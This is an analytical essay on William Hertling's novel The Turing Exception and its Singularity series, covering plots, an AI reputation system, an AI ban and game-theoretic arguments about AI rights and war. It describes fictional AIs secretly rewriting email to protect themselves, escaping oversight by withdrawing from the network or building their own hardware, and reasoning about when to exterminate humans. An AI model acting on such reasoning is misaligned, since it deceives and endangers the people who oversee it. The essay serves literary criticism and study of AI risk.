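# The Turing Exception, William Hertling's novel about a war between humans and outlawed AIs

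## The novel, its author and the world built in the first three books

*The Turing Exception* is a science fiction novel by the American programmer William Hertling about a war between humans and artificial intelligences in the mid-2040s. In the story, the United States and China outlaw advanced AI, and an underground collective of AIs called XOR concludes that Earth can keep humans or AIs but not both. Liquididea Press published the book on 5 March 2015, and the paperback has 304 pages, according to the bookseller Book and Mortar's listing, *The Turing Exception*. The press name is a little misleading, because Hertling says in his own announcement, also titled *The Turing Exception*, that the novel is independently published, that nobody is backing or promoting it, and that he depends entirely on readers' word of mouth.

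The book is the last of four in the Singularity series, named after the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. *Avogadro Corp* appeared in 2011, *A.I. Apocalypse* in May 2012 and *The Last Firewall* in August 2013. Each story takes place about ten years after the one before. Hertling's announcement sets the fourth in 2043, while the programmer John Walker, who reviewed the whole series on his website, gives 2045 in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018). Both are probably right, since the book runs through a few years very quickly at the start to set up the main action, as the venture capitalist Brad Feld noticed when he read the manuscript before publication. Feld also noticed that Hertling spends little time on his characters' backgrounds because this is book four, so a newcomer needs to read the first three books, or at least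 know their outlines.

### From software to fiction

Hertling came to novels from engineering. He co-founded the computer-security company Tripwire and served as its Director of Engineering, and he worked at Hewlett-Packard as a web strategist and software developer, where he obtained patents on networking protocols, printing and web applications. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *William Hertling, MSc, MBA*, lists these jobs and describes how he wired seven phone lines into the back of an Apple IIe to build an online chat system in the days of bulletin boards. His career shows in the plots of the series, where the first AI begins as an office software project short of servers and the next ones begin as a computer virus.

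In *William Hertling*, the introduction to a podcast interview, Danaylov (2014) names William Gibson, Charles Stross, Cory Doctorow and Walter Jon Williams among the writers who influenced Hertling. They also talked about how somebody challenged Hertling to become a science fiction author, and how he outlined his first plot on a paper napkin. Stross's *Accelerando* seems to have influenced him most. Hertling writes in *A.I. Books*, an annotated list of his favourite AI fiction, that it made any science fiction that ignored the singularity look implausible to him. He found Daniel Suarez's *Daemon*, about a dead game designer's program that acts on the world through texts, emails and phone calls, so good that he nearly gave up on *Avogadro Corp*, which he was editing at the time.

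Two other books on that list explore ideas close to those in *The Turing Exception*. Hertling says Warwick Collins's *Computer One* argues compellingly that AIs would probably try to wipe out humans pre-emptively, which is roughly what XOR concludes. He praises Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* for showing AIs that grow and learn much as people do. His own AIs learn the same way, and his whole scheme for governing them depends on it.

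### The first three novels

In *Avogadro Corp*, David Ryan and Mike Williams are developers at an internet company that closely resembles Google. They are building ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, a program that studies a recipient's past emails and suggests wording more likely to persuade them. It works uncannily well, but it uses so much computing power that a manager threatens to throw it off the servers. According to Walker's plot summary in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, Ryan responds by letting ELOPe read the company's internal email and silently rewrite it to defend and advance the project. Soon 5,000 servers arrive from other divisions, and people who investigate too closely are locked out of their accounts. David Wayland (2012), who reviewed the first two novels for the newsletter *Prometheus*, adds that someone, or something, requests remote-controlled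 weapons to arm an offshore data centre, and that when Ryan tries to remove his code, he no longer can.

Nobody in the book sets out to build a mind. Walker leaves open whether ELOPe is conscious at this stage, but the plot works either way, because ELOPe's ability to rewrite mail and its standing instruction to protect the project are enough to cause the events that follow. After this rough start, ELOPe becomes a largely benign influence, and the few people who know about it keep it secret.

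*A.I. Apocalypse* is set ten years later. Mike Williams now runs the separate company that houses ELOPe. Leon Tsarev is a high school student who wants to study biology and whose uncle writes viruses for the Russian mafia. After the mafia threatens his uncle and then him, Leon writes a virus called Phage. It evolves and takes useful algorithms from the machines it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. While Leon sleeps, Phage infects most of the world's networked devices, and telephones, door locks, vehicles and utilities stop working. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2015) recounts that pieces of the virus then combine because they achieve more together than apart, forming a software equivalent of multicellular life that becomes conscious.

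Many hundreds of thousands of individual AIs wake, by Hertling's estimate, and he says he wanted to work out realistically how they would judge each other, make decisions and trade. Some of them, in Wayland's account, see the benefit of trading with humans. The most aggressive declare war on ELOPe and the humans, and a worldwide battle takes place within minutes. This division among the AIs matters later because the fourth novel also has AIs on both sides.

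By 2035, when *The Last Firewall* takes place, AI drives eighty percent of the global economy, there is one AI for every ten people, and robots have taken the jobs of half of all Americans, according to Warwick's *After the singularity*. Poverty has ended, and a guaranteed income lets people live as they like. Most young people have neural implants connecting their brains directly to the network. Then nearly 700 people die through their implants. The investigation leads towards a rogue AI named Adam, which plans to use an anti-AI movement, the People's Party, to cause a social collapse from which AIs would emerge as rulers. Humans with implants stop it, in what Walker calls a narrow escape from extinction.

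Catherine Matthews, known as Cat, does the most to stop Adam. When she was an infant, years before brain implants were available to the public, doctors gave her one to stop life-threatening seizures. As a result, she can manipulate the network, and other people through their implants, in ways nobody else can. She enters the series as a fugitive, having accidentally killed several men who were attacking an unarmed robot. By the time of *The Turing Exception*, she has married Leon, and they have a daughter, Ada, whose own powers are just beginning to show. The family lives with Mike on Cortes Island, off the west coast of Canada, where AI is still legal.

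Two AIs belong to this circle. One is Helena, a friend and ally from the earlier books. Hertling's announcement describes the other only as an ancient AI "long believed dead", but a reader identifies it as a revived ELOPe in a review copied on the shopping site Desertcart.

### How the reputation system works

The Institute for Applied Ethics, formed after the war of 2025, has a charter to work out how humans and AIs can live together. Mike and Leon run it. Both have some experience of the difficulty, since each had a hand in accidentally releasing an AI on the world.

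A scene in *The Last Firewall* explains why people can't simply build rules into AIs, as in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Asimov's robots obey three laws, in order of priority: a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, it must obey orders, and it must protect itself. Mike Steinborn quotes the scene in his Goodreads review of the novel. Leon explains that AIs grow out of collections of algorithms and neural networks, so there is no place to write such a law. Helena adds that any attempt runs into endless questions about what counts as a robot, a human being or an injury. Another character, Mike, says that an AI instead learns what others expect of it as a baby does, only much faster, and needs an "ongoing, adaptive guide to correct behavior".

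A reputation system guides the AIs' behaviour. In 2035 the Institute licenses and supervises every AI, and holds it to a set of incentives meant to keep its conduct in line with human values. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016), these incentives work alongside a system of peer reputation, in which an AI's standing depends on the judgement of those it deals with. According to Hertling's announcement, an AI improves its reputation by being trustworthy and contributing to human society. The system gives power and privileges to AIs that do well on both, and withholds privileges and freedoms from those that do badly.

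An AI's class determines how much computing power it may have, and a higher number means more. Class IV, which the strongest AIs have reached by 2035, means an intelligence a thousand times greater than a human's. A bad reputation harms an AI much more than a poor credit score harms a person, because an AI that loses computing power loses some of its ability to think. In the fourth novel, a worldwide limit holds every AI to Class II, which leaves the strongest with a fraction of the intelligence they remember having.

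The Institute's enforcement teams back up the incentives with force, and one team disappears while investigating the implant deaths. Another Goodreads reader delights in a much cruder safeguard, quoting the rule that a red baseball bat must hang wherever more than a dozen computers stand together, so that a human can start smashing them.

Hertling's description of the reputation system changed between the two books. In *The Last Firewall is here*, Hertling (2013) wrote that the Institute "keeps the peace" through social reputation, though the same post lists the consequences of using reputation for "governmental control" among the novel's themes. By 2015 he was calling it a "rigid caste reputation system". "Caste" is an odd word for a ranking in which one rises by behaving well, but it makes more sense from the position of an AI near the bottom, whose capacity to think depends on its usefulness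 to a society run by somebody else.

### Where it breaks

Feld, who appears as a minor character in *The Last Firewall*, compared Hertling's novel with Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Both are set in roughly the middle of the twenty-first century. Asimov's machines have three laws and Hertling's have what Feld calls a "complex reputational system". Feld thinks both systems break, evolve or become hard to predict. He finds Asimov's future calmer, with humans solidly in control even during conflict. He thinks Hertling's is harsher because Hertling understands recursion and follows through on how quickly AIs can go from one stage to the next.

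The comparison is good, but the two schemes fail for different reasons. A fixed law fails when its wording doesn't fit the case, which is Helena's objection. Social incentives can cope with unforeseen cases, because the other members of the society can change what they will tolerate. But the incentives work only on someone who belongs to that society. Mike admits this in the scene Steinborn copied out, where he says that social pressure sometimes fails to produce a properly socialised being, "whether human or AI".

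Adam shows how an AI can escape the reputation system. It cuts itself off from the global network, so its peers have no behaviour to judge, and a low score would not affect it anyway. Normally, an AI that withdrew would struggle to get more computing power, because that depends on its reputation. But an AI that can get computing power another way no longer needs a good reputation, so the system cannot reward or punish it.

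An AI's class is also a poor guide to its power. A reader on Goodreads calls Adam a Class IV AI, the same grade as Shizoko, the network expert who notices the pattern in the murders. But Fourmilab describes the heroes' adversary as far more intelligent than the most powerful licensed AIs. The most likely explanation is that a class records what an AI is permitted to be, so Adam could have kept the grade long after outgrowing it without anyone outside knowing.

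Speed makes this worse, because reputation builds up over many dealings and works only if a society can survive the first few bad ones and respond. The Institute has reason to doubt that it can, since the AI of 2025 was far weaker than those of 2035 and nearly destroyed technological civilisation within twenty-four hours without knowing what it was doing. When AIs are a thousand times more intelligent than people, a system that catches almost every offender may not catch enough of them.

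Walker identifies a second fear at the Institute, about the humans. The Institute draws its authority from a political bargain in which people accept AIs more intelligent than themselves in return for an economic boom. Half the humans are out of work, though none are poor, and the People's Party has begun to take its opposition from the legislature into the streets. Although the reputation system strongly motivates AIs to earn the trust of the humans around them, it gives humans no reason to keep trusting AIs after one has come close to killing everybody.

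## From the destruction of Miami to a world war

In 2043, a pool of nanotech, machines the size of molecules, starts copying itself out of control in South Florida. The US military uses a nuclear weapon on Miami to get rid of the machines, killing millions of people, according to Vicky's detailed review on Goodreads. Because the machines can copy themselves, any that survive the bomb could spread again. Whoever orders the strike therefore has to destroy everywhere they may have reached, including the people who live there, before anyone knows exactly how far they have spread. Angie Boyter, another Goodreads reviewer, says the US president faces a choice about killing a large number of people to save humanity. She seems to mean Miami, though the war may force a similar choice later.

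Hertling writes in his announcement that the runaway nanotech "leads to the destruction of Miami", which allows for the bomb's role. In the Goodreads version of his description, the nanotech destroys the city, with no room for the bomb. Americans in the story seem to remember the event this second way. Walker writes in his Fourmilab review that "Miami" becomes a word of dread, like "nineleven" four decades earlier, and that people also call the event SFTA, for South Florida Terrorist Attack. That name implies a deliberate attack, whereas "runaway" suggests an accident. If Vicky is right about the bomb, the American government did much of the killing.

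Reviewers' accounts differ on whether there was an attack. Walker describes an AI beginning to break out of its limits. Jon Spriggs, also on Goodreads, says the AIs attack humanity in retaliation after discovering a shutdown command in their own code. He doesn't mention Miami, and neither Vicky nor Walker mentions the command. The discovery may explain who released the nanotech and why, or it may belong to a separate episode. If Spriggs is right, the AIs had a real grievance, because humans had promised them power and privileges in return for good behaviour while keeping a hidden way to switch them off.

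### What the ban forbids and what it costs

In Vicky's account, most Americans demand that AIs leave the country after the destruction of Miami, and the United States and China forbid AI. Spriggs also puts the attack first, followed by the two countries shutting down all complex AI inside their borders. Walker says the restrictions began before Miami, when the United States reacted to Adam, the rogue AI of *The Last Firewall*, and China joined. In his account, the destruction of Miami led to tighter restrictions.

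Hertling's own descriptions fit Vicky and Spriggs's account better. In the announcement, humans and AIs still live in a "precarious balance of power" in 2043, and "everything changes" with Miami. That would be odd wording if the United States had already outlawed advanced AI and wrecked its economy. The description Hertling supplied to the book trade puts XOR's conclusion in 2045, which leaves about two years after Miami for the ban to damage the economy. A reviewer could easily put the events of those years in the wrong order. Both accounts could still be partly true, since the United States may have passed some limits after Adam and a near-total ban after Miami.

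The order of events affects who looks responsible. In Vicky's version, a terrified public reacts to the destruction of Miami. In Walker's, the government has already impoverished the country over a threat its citizens had survived, and the city is destroyed anyway.

Walker explains the American law most clearly. It permits only AIs of limited power that are completely subordinate to human commands. It also bans the export of AIs, so the powerful ones already in the country can neither run there nor move abroad. This conflicts slightly with Vicky's mention of expulsion, because an expelled AI could keep running in Canada. Walker's version is more convincing because Cat spends much of her time smuggling AIs out of the United States, which she would have no reason to do if they could leave legally. The law also strands millions of uploads, human minds that run as software, because they need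 the same powerful computers as the AIs.

China has its own motive, which Walker says is mainly the Communist Party's fear of losing control to AI. Everywhere else, humans and AIs still live together under the guidelines of the Institute for Applied Ethics.

With about 80% of the world's economy running on AI, Walker says, the ban causes an economic disaster and "a substantial die-off of the population". He gives no number of deaths and doesn't explain how people die, but the setting of the third novel suggests that shortages kill them. By 2035, half of all people were out of work and lived on a guaranteed income, and AIs produced most of what that income could buy. When the government switches off the AIs, people still receive their payments, but there is far less food, medicine and transport to buy, and few of the unemployed have worked recently enough to take over the AIs' jobs.

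The loss can't have been the full 80%, because weak, obedient AIs remain legal and most countries keep the AIs they have. But the United States and China together produced roughly two fifths of the world's output when Hertling was writing, and other countries trade with both, so the damage would very likely have spread to them too.

Walker says that after Miami's destruction, a global limit holds every AI to Class II, even in countries that never joined the ban. A Class IV AI in Europe with a perfect record loses most of its mental capacity because of what happened in Florida. The limit also breaks the bargain behind the reputation system, because AIs can no longer earn anything above Class II.

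None of the reviewers explains how Washington persuades the rest of the world to accept the limit, and Hertling may not spend much time on it. The Cult of Me (2016), an otherwise admiring blog review, calls geopolitics the book's weakest part because the story deals with it so little.

### The Supreme Court removes the president

At some point in this political upheaval, according to a Goodreads review by a reader named Joshua, the US Supreme Court declares the president unfit and removes them from office. Joshua calls this an incredibly important part of the political changes in the book, but it annoyed him because he says it can't happen. In his view, a sworn-in president leaves office early only by resigning, dying, or being impeached and convicted.

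Joshua is right about the Court. The Constitution gives the House of Representatives the sole power to impeach a president, or bring charges, and the Senate the sole power to try the case. Conviction takes two thirds of the senators present. The Chief Justice presides over a president's trial, but the senators decide the verdict. The Constitution gives the Court no power to start this process or replace it with its own ruling.

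He leaves out the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, which covers a president who cannot do the job. Under its fourth section, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties" of the office. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president. If the president disputes this, the vice president and the Cabinet majority have four days to repeat their declaration. Congress then normally has 21 days to decide, and the president gets the powers back unless two thirds of both houses vote against it. The president keeps the office throughout and loses only its powers, so Joshua's list of ways to lose the office is still correct. For a thriller, though, the result is much the same because someone else gives the orders.

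The amendment doesn't give the Court a role either. The closest it comes is letting Congress choose some "other body" to act in place of the Cabinet, which could conceivably be a panel of judges. But the judges could act only with the vice president, and Congress would still settle any dispute. Hertling could have used this clause to get the same result in his plot. He could also have invented a new amendment, since the story takes place almost thirty years after he published it. But Joshua mentions nothing of the kind, so the objection holds for the episode as he describes it.

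### XOR and the outbreak in the desert

XOR gains most from the ban and the Class II limit. In Vicky's account, the collective emerges from the unrest that the ban causes among AIs. Walker describes it as a shadowy group that existed before Miami, and says traffic on its hidden network and sites grew after the limit took effect. The accounts are broadly consistent if XOR began as a fringe group and the limit brought it a much larger following. Spriggs adds that some AIs had always assumed war was coming, and that the ban only made them hurry.

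XOR constantly runs simulations to determine whether AIs are more likely to survive with a war or without one. When war starts to look safer, it prepares to exterminate humanity. Cat, Leon and Mike believe they have only months left to find an alternative to war.

The threat becomes visible when AIs break out in the African desert, which lies outside the two countries with a ban and, as Walker points out, has abundant solar power. There the AIs begin turning the ground into computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The added computing power makes them more intelligent, which helps them find better ways of making computronium. The Class II limit no longer constrains them because they can make their own hardware out of sand. Unlike Adam, which escaped the reputation system by cutting itself off from the global network, these AIs act in the open.

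Walker admires how Hertling conveys the speed of an adversary that grows exponentially. That speed is the main problem. A one-hectare patch of computronium that kept doubling would need about thirty doublings to cover an area the size of the Sahara, and only four more to cover all the land on Earth. For most of that time it would look like a small problem in an empty place, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would have little time left to act. A patch that spread only at its edges would grow more slowly, unless it also started new patches elsewhere.

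By this stage, Walker says, the AIs are past negotiating. The war is very short. Humans and AIs fight on both sides, and the weapons include nuclear bombs, nanobots and electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that burn out electronics. A pulse strong enough to stop XOR could also disable or kill the book's heroes, along with any friendly AI in range. Cat, Leon and Ada have brain implants, and Vicky says Mike now has a human brain in a robotic body.

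Olof, a Goodreads reader, found Hertling's description of the fighting too broad. He thought the "12-minute World war" in *A.I. Apocalypse* felt more real because Hertling had worked it out in more detail. A customer review on Desertcart describes politicians who won't risk losing face and military chiefs who think only of brute force, regardless of the harm to people. The same reviewer sees a pattern in the series, in which somebody makes an impulsive choice for short-term reasons and the consequences escalate far beyond that person. David Ryan does this with ELOPe in the first novel, and Leon does it with his virus in the second. In the fourth, several people do it one after another until nobody can turn back.

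That plot summary is fair, but it makes the decisions sound more foolish than they are. Someone may have had to stop the nanotech at Miami, and after losing a city, voters had good reason to fear AI. The Class II limit is the hardest step to defend, because it punished the AIs that had kept to the agreement.

### Cortes Island and the return of ELOPe

The people best placed to stop the war live on Cortes Island. Walker says the family is settled there as the novel begins, while Vicky says they left the United States because of growing hostility to AI and anything related to it. None of the four is fully human any more, so it is easy to see why they left. Cat goes on missions while Leon stays at home with their young daughter, and he resents it.

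The island also has servers, where Cat restarts stranded AIs and uploads that she has copied out of the United States. When the war comes, the group therefore has AIs on its side that owe their freedom to humans and know exactly what the ban did to them. The American government has spent the same two years getting rid of any AI strong enough to help it. Viktor Malieichyk, a reader on Goodreads, complains that humanity is helpless and only the main characters can do anything. This is common in thrillers, but here the ban explains it, at least in the United States and China.

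Even so, AIs rescued from American servers would be no match for an enemy that is converting a desert, but ELOPe improves their chances. Readers of the second novel had reason to think that this first AI was dead. In Fourmilab, Walker refers to "a prescient AI who got out decades ago", which must be ELOPe. If it left around the time of the AI war of 2025, before the Institute existed, it would never have had a licence or a class, and nobody could have reduced it to Class II. It has also had about twenty years to develop without interference.

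Vicky calls ELOPe pro-human and says it became close to Mike. Its loyalty does not come from the reputation system. Adam and ELOPe both become powerful beyond the Institute's reach, but Adam tries to take over the world, while ELOPe comes back to help. John, another Goodreads reader, loves that an older AI comes to the rescue after humans make hasty and sometimes baseless decisions. He adds that bombs and old thinking can't always win.

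### How the novel ends

Spoiler warning: the following paragraphs give away the outcome of the war, as far as reviewers have revealed it.

Humanity does not win by defeating XOR in battle. A Desertcart customer writes that this is not a story of good guys beating bad guys, because everyone acts out of self-interest and bias, and that the ending leaves "a sense of loss". Vicky says the singularity has arrived by the last page. Walker ends his plot summary with "If you can't beat 'em….", leaving out "join 'em".

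This most likely means that the heroes save people by joining them to the machines. The series was already heading this way in *The Last Firewall*, where Walker noted in Fourmilab that the heroes might have to become more than human to win. By the fourth novel, millions of people have already uploaded themselves. Olof jokes that Cybertron, the machine planet of the *Transformers* stories, turns out to be far away in time, not space, which suggests that Earth becomes something like a world of machines. In his announcement, Hertling describes the central decision as how much Cat and her allies will sacrifice to save humanity.

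Walker ends his review by remarking that forgetting is sometimes essential to survival, and then asks what "we" might have forgotten. He may be hinting that the survivors no longer remember the war, or don't know what kind of world they now live in. None of these readers describes the final scene, so this is a guess. But it would explain why Sean Randall, who enjoyed the ending, also found it "unfortunate in its implications in terms of morality", since people who have forgotten what happened to them can hardly have a say in it.

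John says ELOPe, Helena and Mike stay in the story until the end. The Cult of Me found both "a grim inevitability" and some surprises in the conclusion. Vicky thinks Hertling left himself a "back door" in the plot that would let him write a novel about life after the singularity.

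## AI rights, and whether a ban makes war more likely

Before the war, an AI's treatment depends mostly on which country its computers are in. In most of the world, it can earn power and privileges through the reputation system, at least until the Class II limit. In the United States, it has to obey humans, however good its record. Walker, in his Fourmilab review, calls the American AIs "slaves". The word is fair if they have wants of their own, because they can't refuse an order, leave the country or earn better treatment. But the AIs that remain legal may be too simple to want anything, and Walker doesn't say how simple they are.

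The ban keeps the powerful American AIs in storage, so they can't even work as slaves. Millions of uploads, who used to be ordinary people and have done nothing wrong, are stuck there too.

Walker says the uploads are in "stasis", which is better than death. Stasis is no better than death if nobody ever restarts them. A stored upload feels nothing, and if somebody restarts it in 2050, it will find that several years have gone by and that its family has lived through them without it. Until then, the upload can't object or hire a lawyer, and it depends on strangers to keep the storage working.

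Cat smuggles these minds to Cortes Island. Walker calls this her "personal underground railroad", after the secret routes and safe houses that helped enslaved Americans escape in the nineteenth century, some of them to Canada. The comparison is imperfect because Cat takes snapshots, which are copies of a mind at one moment. Unless she also deletes the original, it is still in storage in the United States. This hardly matters while the original is off, but if the United States repealed the ban and restarted its stored minds, two people would have the same childhood, the same spouse and the same claim to a house.

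### Were humans and AIs equal before the ban?

The law did not treat AIs and humans equally. In *The Turing Exception (Smashwords Edition)*, Hertling (2015) describes a system that grades AIs, but not humans, on whether humans can trust them and find them useful. An AI that nobody finds useful can lose part of its ability to think, while a human whom no employer wants keeps their whole brain and still gets a guaranteed income.

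AIs had the advantage in ability. The strongest were thousands of times more intelligent than humans, according to Walker, and one had already nearly destroyed civilisation by accident. Humans had good reason to want some control over them, as societies do when they license pilots and surgeons.

The Class II limit also shows that the AIs never had rights in the usual sense. A right protects its holder even when the people who granted it change their minds, but the AIs had only privileges. Coexistence benefited both sides, but only humans could change the terms, and they took those privileges away from every powerful AI at once, including those with perfect records.

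### How XOR decides when to attack

XOR's belief that humans and AIs can't share the Earth would have been enough to justify attacking years earlier. XOR waits because it also cares about winning. It attacks only when its simulations show that AIs are more likely to survive with a war than without one, which Walker describes as when "the curves cross".

An example with invented numbers shows how a ban could make them cross. Suppose XOR is estimating the chance that AIs survive the next ten years. If they wait, they survive unless humans try to shut them all down and succeed. Under coexistence, say there is a 10% chance that humans try, and half of such attempts would succeed. Waiting then carries a 5% chance of being shut down, which leaves a 95% chance of survival. If attacking offers only 60%, XOR waits.

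| Stage (all numbers invented) | Chance humans try to shut down all AIs | Chance AIs survive an attempt | Survival if AIs wait | Survival if AIs attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 10% | 50% | 95% | 60% |
| Ban in the US and China | 40% | 40% | 76% | 55% |
| Worldwide Class II limit | 70% | 20% | 44% | 50% |

Each restriction gives XOR reason to expect another and leaves the AIs less able to resist it. After the Class II limit, XOR attacks even though it is less likely to win than at the start.

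The restrictions also make an attack less likely to succeed, as their supporters intend. War breaks out in the example only because XOR's prospects from waiting worsen faster than its prospects from attacking. If the Class II limit had reduced the chance of a successful attack to 10%, XOR would have kept waiting. Restrictions are therefore most dangerous when they frighten the AIs but leave them able to fight. The limit in the novel does this because AIs can escape it by building their own hardware in a desert.

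The curves could also cross without a ban. If the AIs grew so powerful under coexistence that an attack had a 97% chance of success, XOR would attack humans who had done nothing to it. XOR considers only whether AIs survive, and gives no weight to human lives or to how well the AIs live. Its decision also depends on whether a mind in storage counts as alive. If it does, XOR has less to fear from a shutdown, because someone like Cat might restart the AIs later.

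### Salib and Goldstein's case for rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that real AIs could end up in much the same position as XOR. They consider AIs whose goals conflict with ours and which can plan around what humans are likely to do. These AIs are also moderately powerful, so they would have some chance of winning a war against humanity but would risk losing.

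Under present law, an AI is property, and its owner may delete or reprogram it. The owner has good reason to do so if a replacement would serve the owner's goals better. The AI can't achieve its own goals after deletion, so it has a reason to strike first. Humans can work this out, which gives them a reason to strike even sooner.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with numbers. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and end up with a third of what they would have had in peace. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI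 that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Walker makes the same point about the novel when he asks what AIs have left to negotiate once humans have "crippled and enslaved" them.

Promising not to delete AIs seems like an obvious way to prevent war. Salib and Goldstein model such a law, under which humans can still make AIs spend nearly all their time on human goals. If the AI obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. It obeys because fighting humans who exploit it would bring it only 1,000.

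This peace is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, but AIs left alone would do better by attacking. The AIs also have reason to doubt the promise, since any concession comes out of the humans' own share. The novel's reputation system has this weakness, because AIs that behave are better off than AIs that rebel, but humans decide how much better off, and the Class II limit is a drastic cut.

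Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that nobody can make it accept less by threatening to delete it. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner would probably have destroyed the courts.

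In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack, and it can go on trading. The AI now has something to lose, so fines and other penalties also start to work. Salib and Goldstein would still refuse AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. The society in the novel, by contrast, rewards a well-behaved AI with the computing power to become more intelligent.

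The argument gives little reason to restart the stored uploads. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs rights because it would make humans safer, and a mind in storage can't threaten anybody. The case for restarting the uploads therefore has to be moral. Salib and Goldstein accept that the welfare of AIs may matter too, but they avoid relying on it because philosophers and scientists disagree about which beings are conscious.

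### Where the trading argument is weak

Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out the possibility that trading will suddenly stop. They write that discounting, which means counting later gains for less, would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if the risk of a sudden stop is high enough, no number of deals is enough. If each deal has a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total gain is 3 divided by 0.0006, or 5,000. If the chance is 0.1%, the total falls to 3,000 and a surprise attack looks better. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and if deals were more valuable, trading could remain the better choice at a higher risk. But after two of the world's largest economies outlaw advanced AI in the novel, any AI would have to take this risk seriously.

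Contracts also don't remove the danger that both sides will attack, because an AI that expects humans to attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and recommend granting rights before AIs become dangerous, so that the AIs have evidence that humans mean to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries find a similar effect. But the First World War broke out between countries that traded heavily with one another, and no country has ever had a trading partner that could copy itself, as an AI could.

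The biggest difficulty is that humans need something to sell, and many people in the novel have already lost their jobs to robots. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI might hire people even if it were better than them at everything. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers, but that would take computing time away from finding primes, so it pays a human to maintain them.

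This works if the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to stay alive. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. The AIs in the African desert are close to this point, because their spreading computronium will eventually leave them short of land and sunlight. Before the desert outbreak, contract rights might have prevented the war, but they would be useless once the AIs could take whatever they wanted at little risk.

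### Would XOR have attacked anyway?

Americans in the novel faced a real danger. After losing Miami to runaway nanotech, their government would have been reckless to change nothing. Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs did something very frightening, humans would unite against them, and that AI rights would not prevent this. This is realistic, but it undermines the promise they want humans to make, because a law-abiding AI would know that it could lose its contracts and property for something another AI did. The AIs in the novel lose their higher classes in this way.

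XOR also existed before Miami, at least in Walker's account, and it already believed that humans and AIs couldn't share the planet. Better treatment might not have changed its mind. Salib and Goldstein's model can't settle this because it treats all AIs as a single player. The novel's AIs are divided, as Feld (2014) points out, and XOR doesn't need most of them to want a war if it can start one by itself.

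The ban probably did more to bring supporters to XOR than to give it a motive. After the Class II limit, AIs that had followed the rules found they had gained nothing by doing so. Some of them might have reported XOR or fought it if they had still had something to lose.

The ban also made it harder for humans to see a war coming. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory in which war is a failure of bargaining. If a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting and should prefer any deal that gives it more. The two sides may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because it is hard to measure what an AI can do. The Institute for Applied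 Ethics could supervise AIs that wanted a licence, but not XOR. XOR had also ruled out sharing the Earth, so it wasn't looking for a deal.

The ban in the novel probably makes the war start sooner and harder to win. There is much weaker evidence that it causes a war that would otherwise never have happened.

### Stopping before such minds exist

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for another kind of ban, a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than humans) before anyone builds it. They think training gives an AI drives that only roughly match what its developers wanted. In their view, a superintelligence acting on those drives would probably kill everyone as a side effect, because keeping humans alive is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. Its developers would have to succeed on the first attempt,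 like engineers who can't repair a space probe after launch.

The failure of the novel's ban is poor evidence against this proposal. Hertling's governments act after millions of AIs and uploads exist, so they have to imprison some minds and frighten the others. If nobody had built the AIs, there would be no XOR to run simulations. His ban also covers only two countries, which leaves AIs free to develop everywhere else. A worldwide halt might still lead to war if one country refused to stop, but the war would be between countries.

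Salib and Goldstein write that forbidding dangerous AIs until somebody can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible", but they see political, geostrategic and practical obstacles, so they ask what the law should do if such AIs appear anyway. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that good treatment won't restrain an AI that could easily defeat humanity. But they think AIs could remain less powerful than that for a long time, even after overtaking humans at most tasks. If this is wrong, there may be little time in which rights could help.

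### What Hertling thought about the danger

Hertling did not want to stop AI research. In 2014, while his editor had the manuscript of *The Turing Exception*, he wrote a blog post defending Elon Musk, whom many people had ridiculed for comparing AI development to summoning a demon. Hertling thought the danger was possible but not certain, and didn't expect it to take the form of armed robots, "despite the fiction I write".

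He listed five ways in which AI could do harm:

- A programming bug could shut down the power grid.
- An AI could pursue its goal without considering people, like a mining robot that digs up the foundations of buildings.
- Several systems could interact badly, as when automated stock trading nearly caused a financial collapse.
- An AI could decide to attack because it is angry or sees humans as a threat.
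- A terrorist could use AI to develop nanotech and program it to kill people.

XOR belongs in the fourth group. Miami could belong in the first or the fifth, depending on whether the nanotech escaped by accident or somebody released it. Giving AIs rights would mainly help prevent deliberate attacks by AIs, since a bug in the power grid doesn't depend on how people treat the software. A ban on powerful AI could reduce all five dangers, but it would mean giving up the benefits Hertling hoped for, including shorter working hours, longer lives and a healthier planet.

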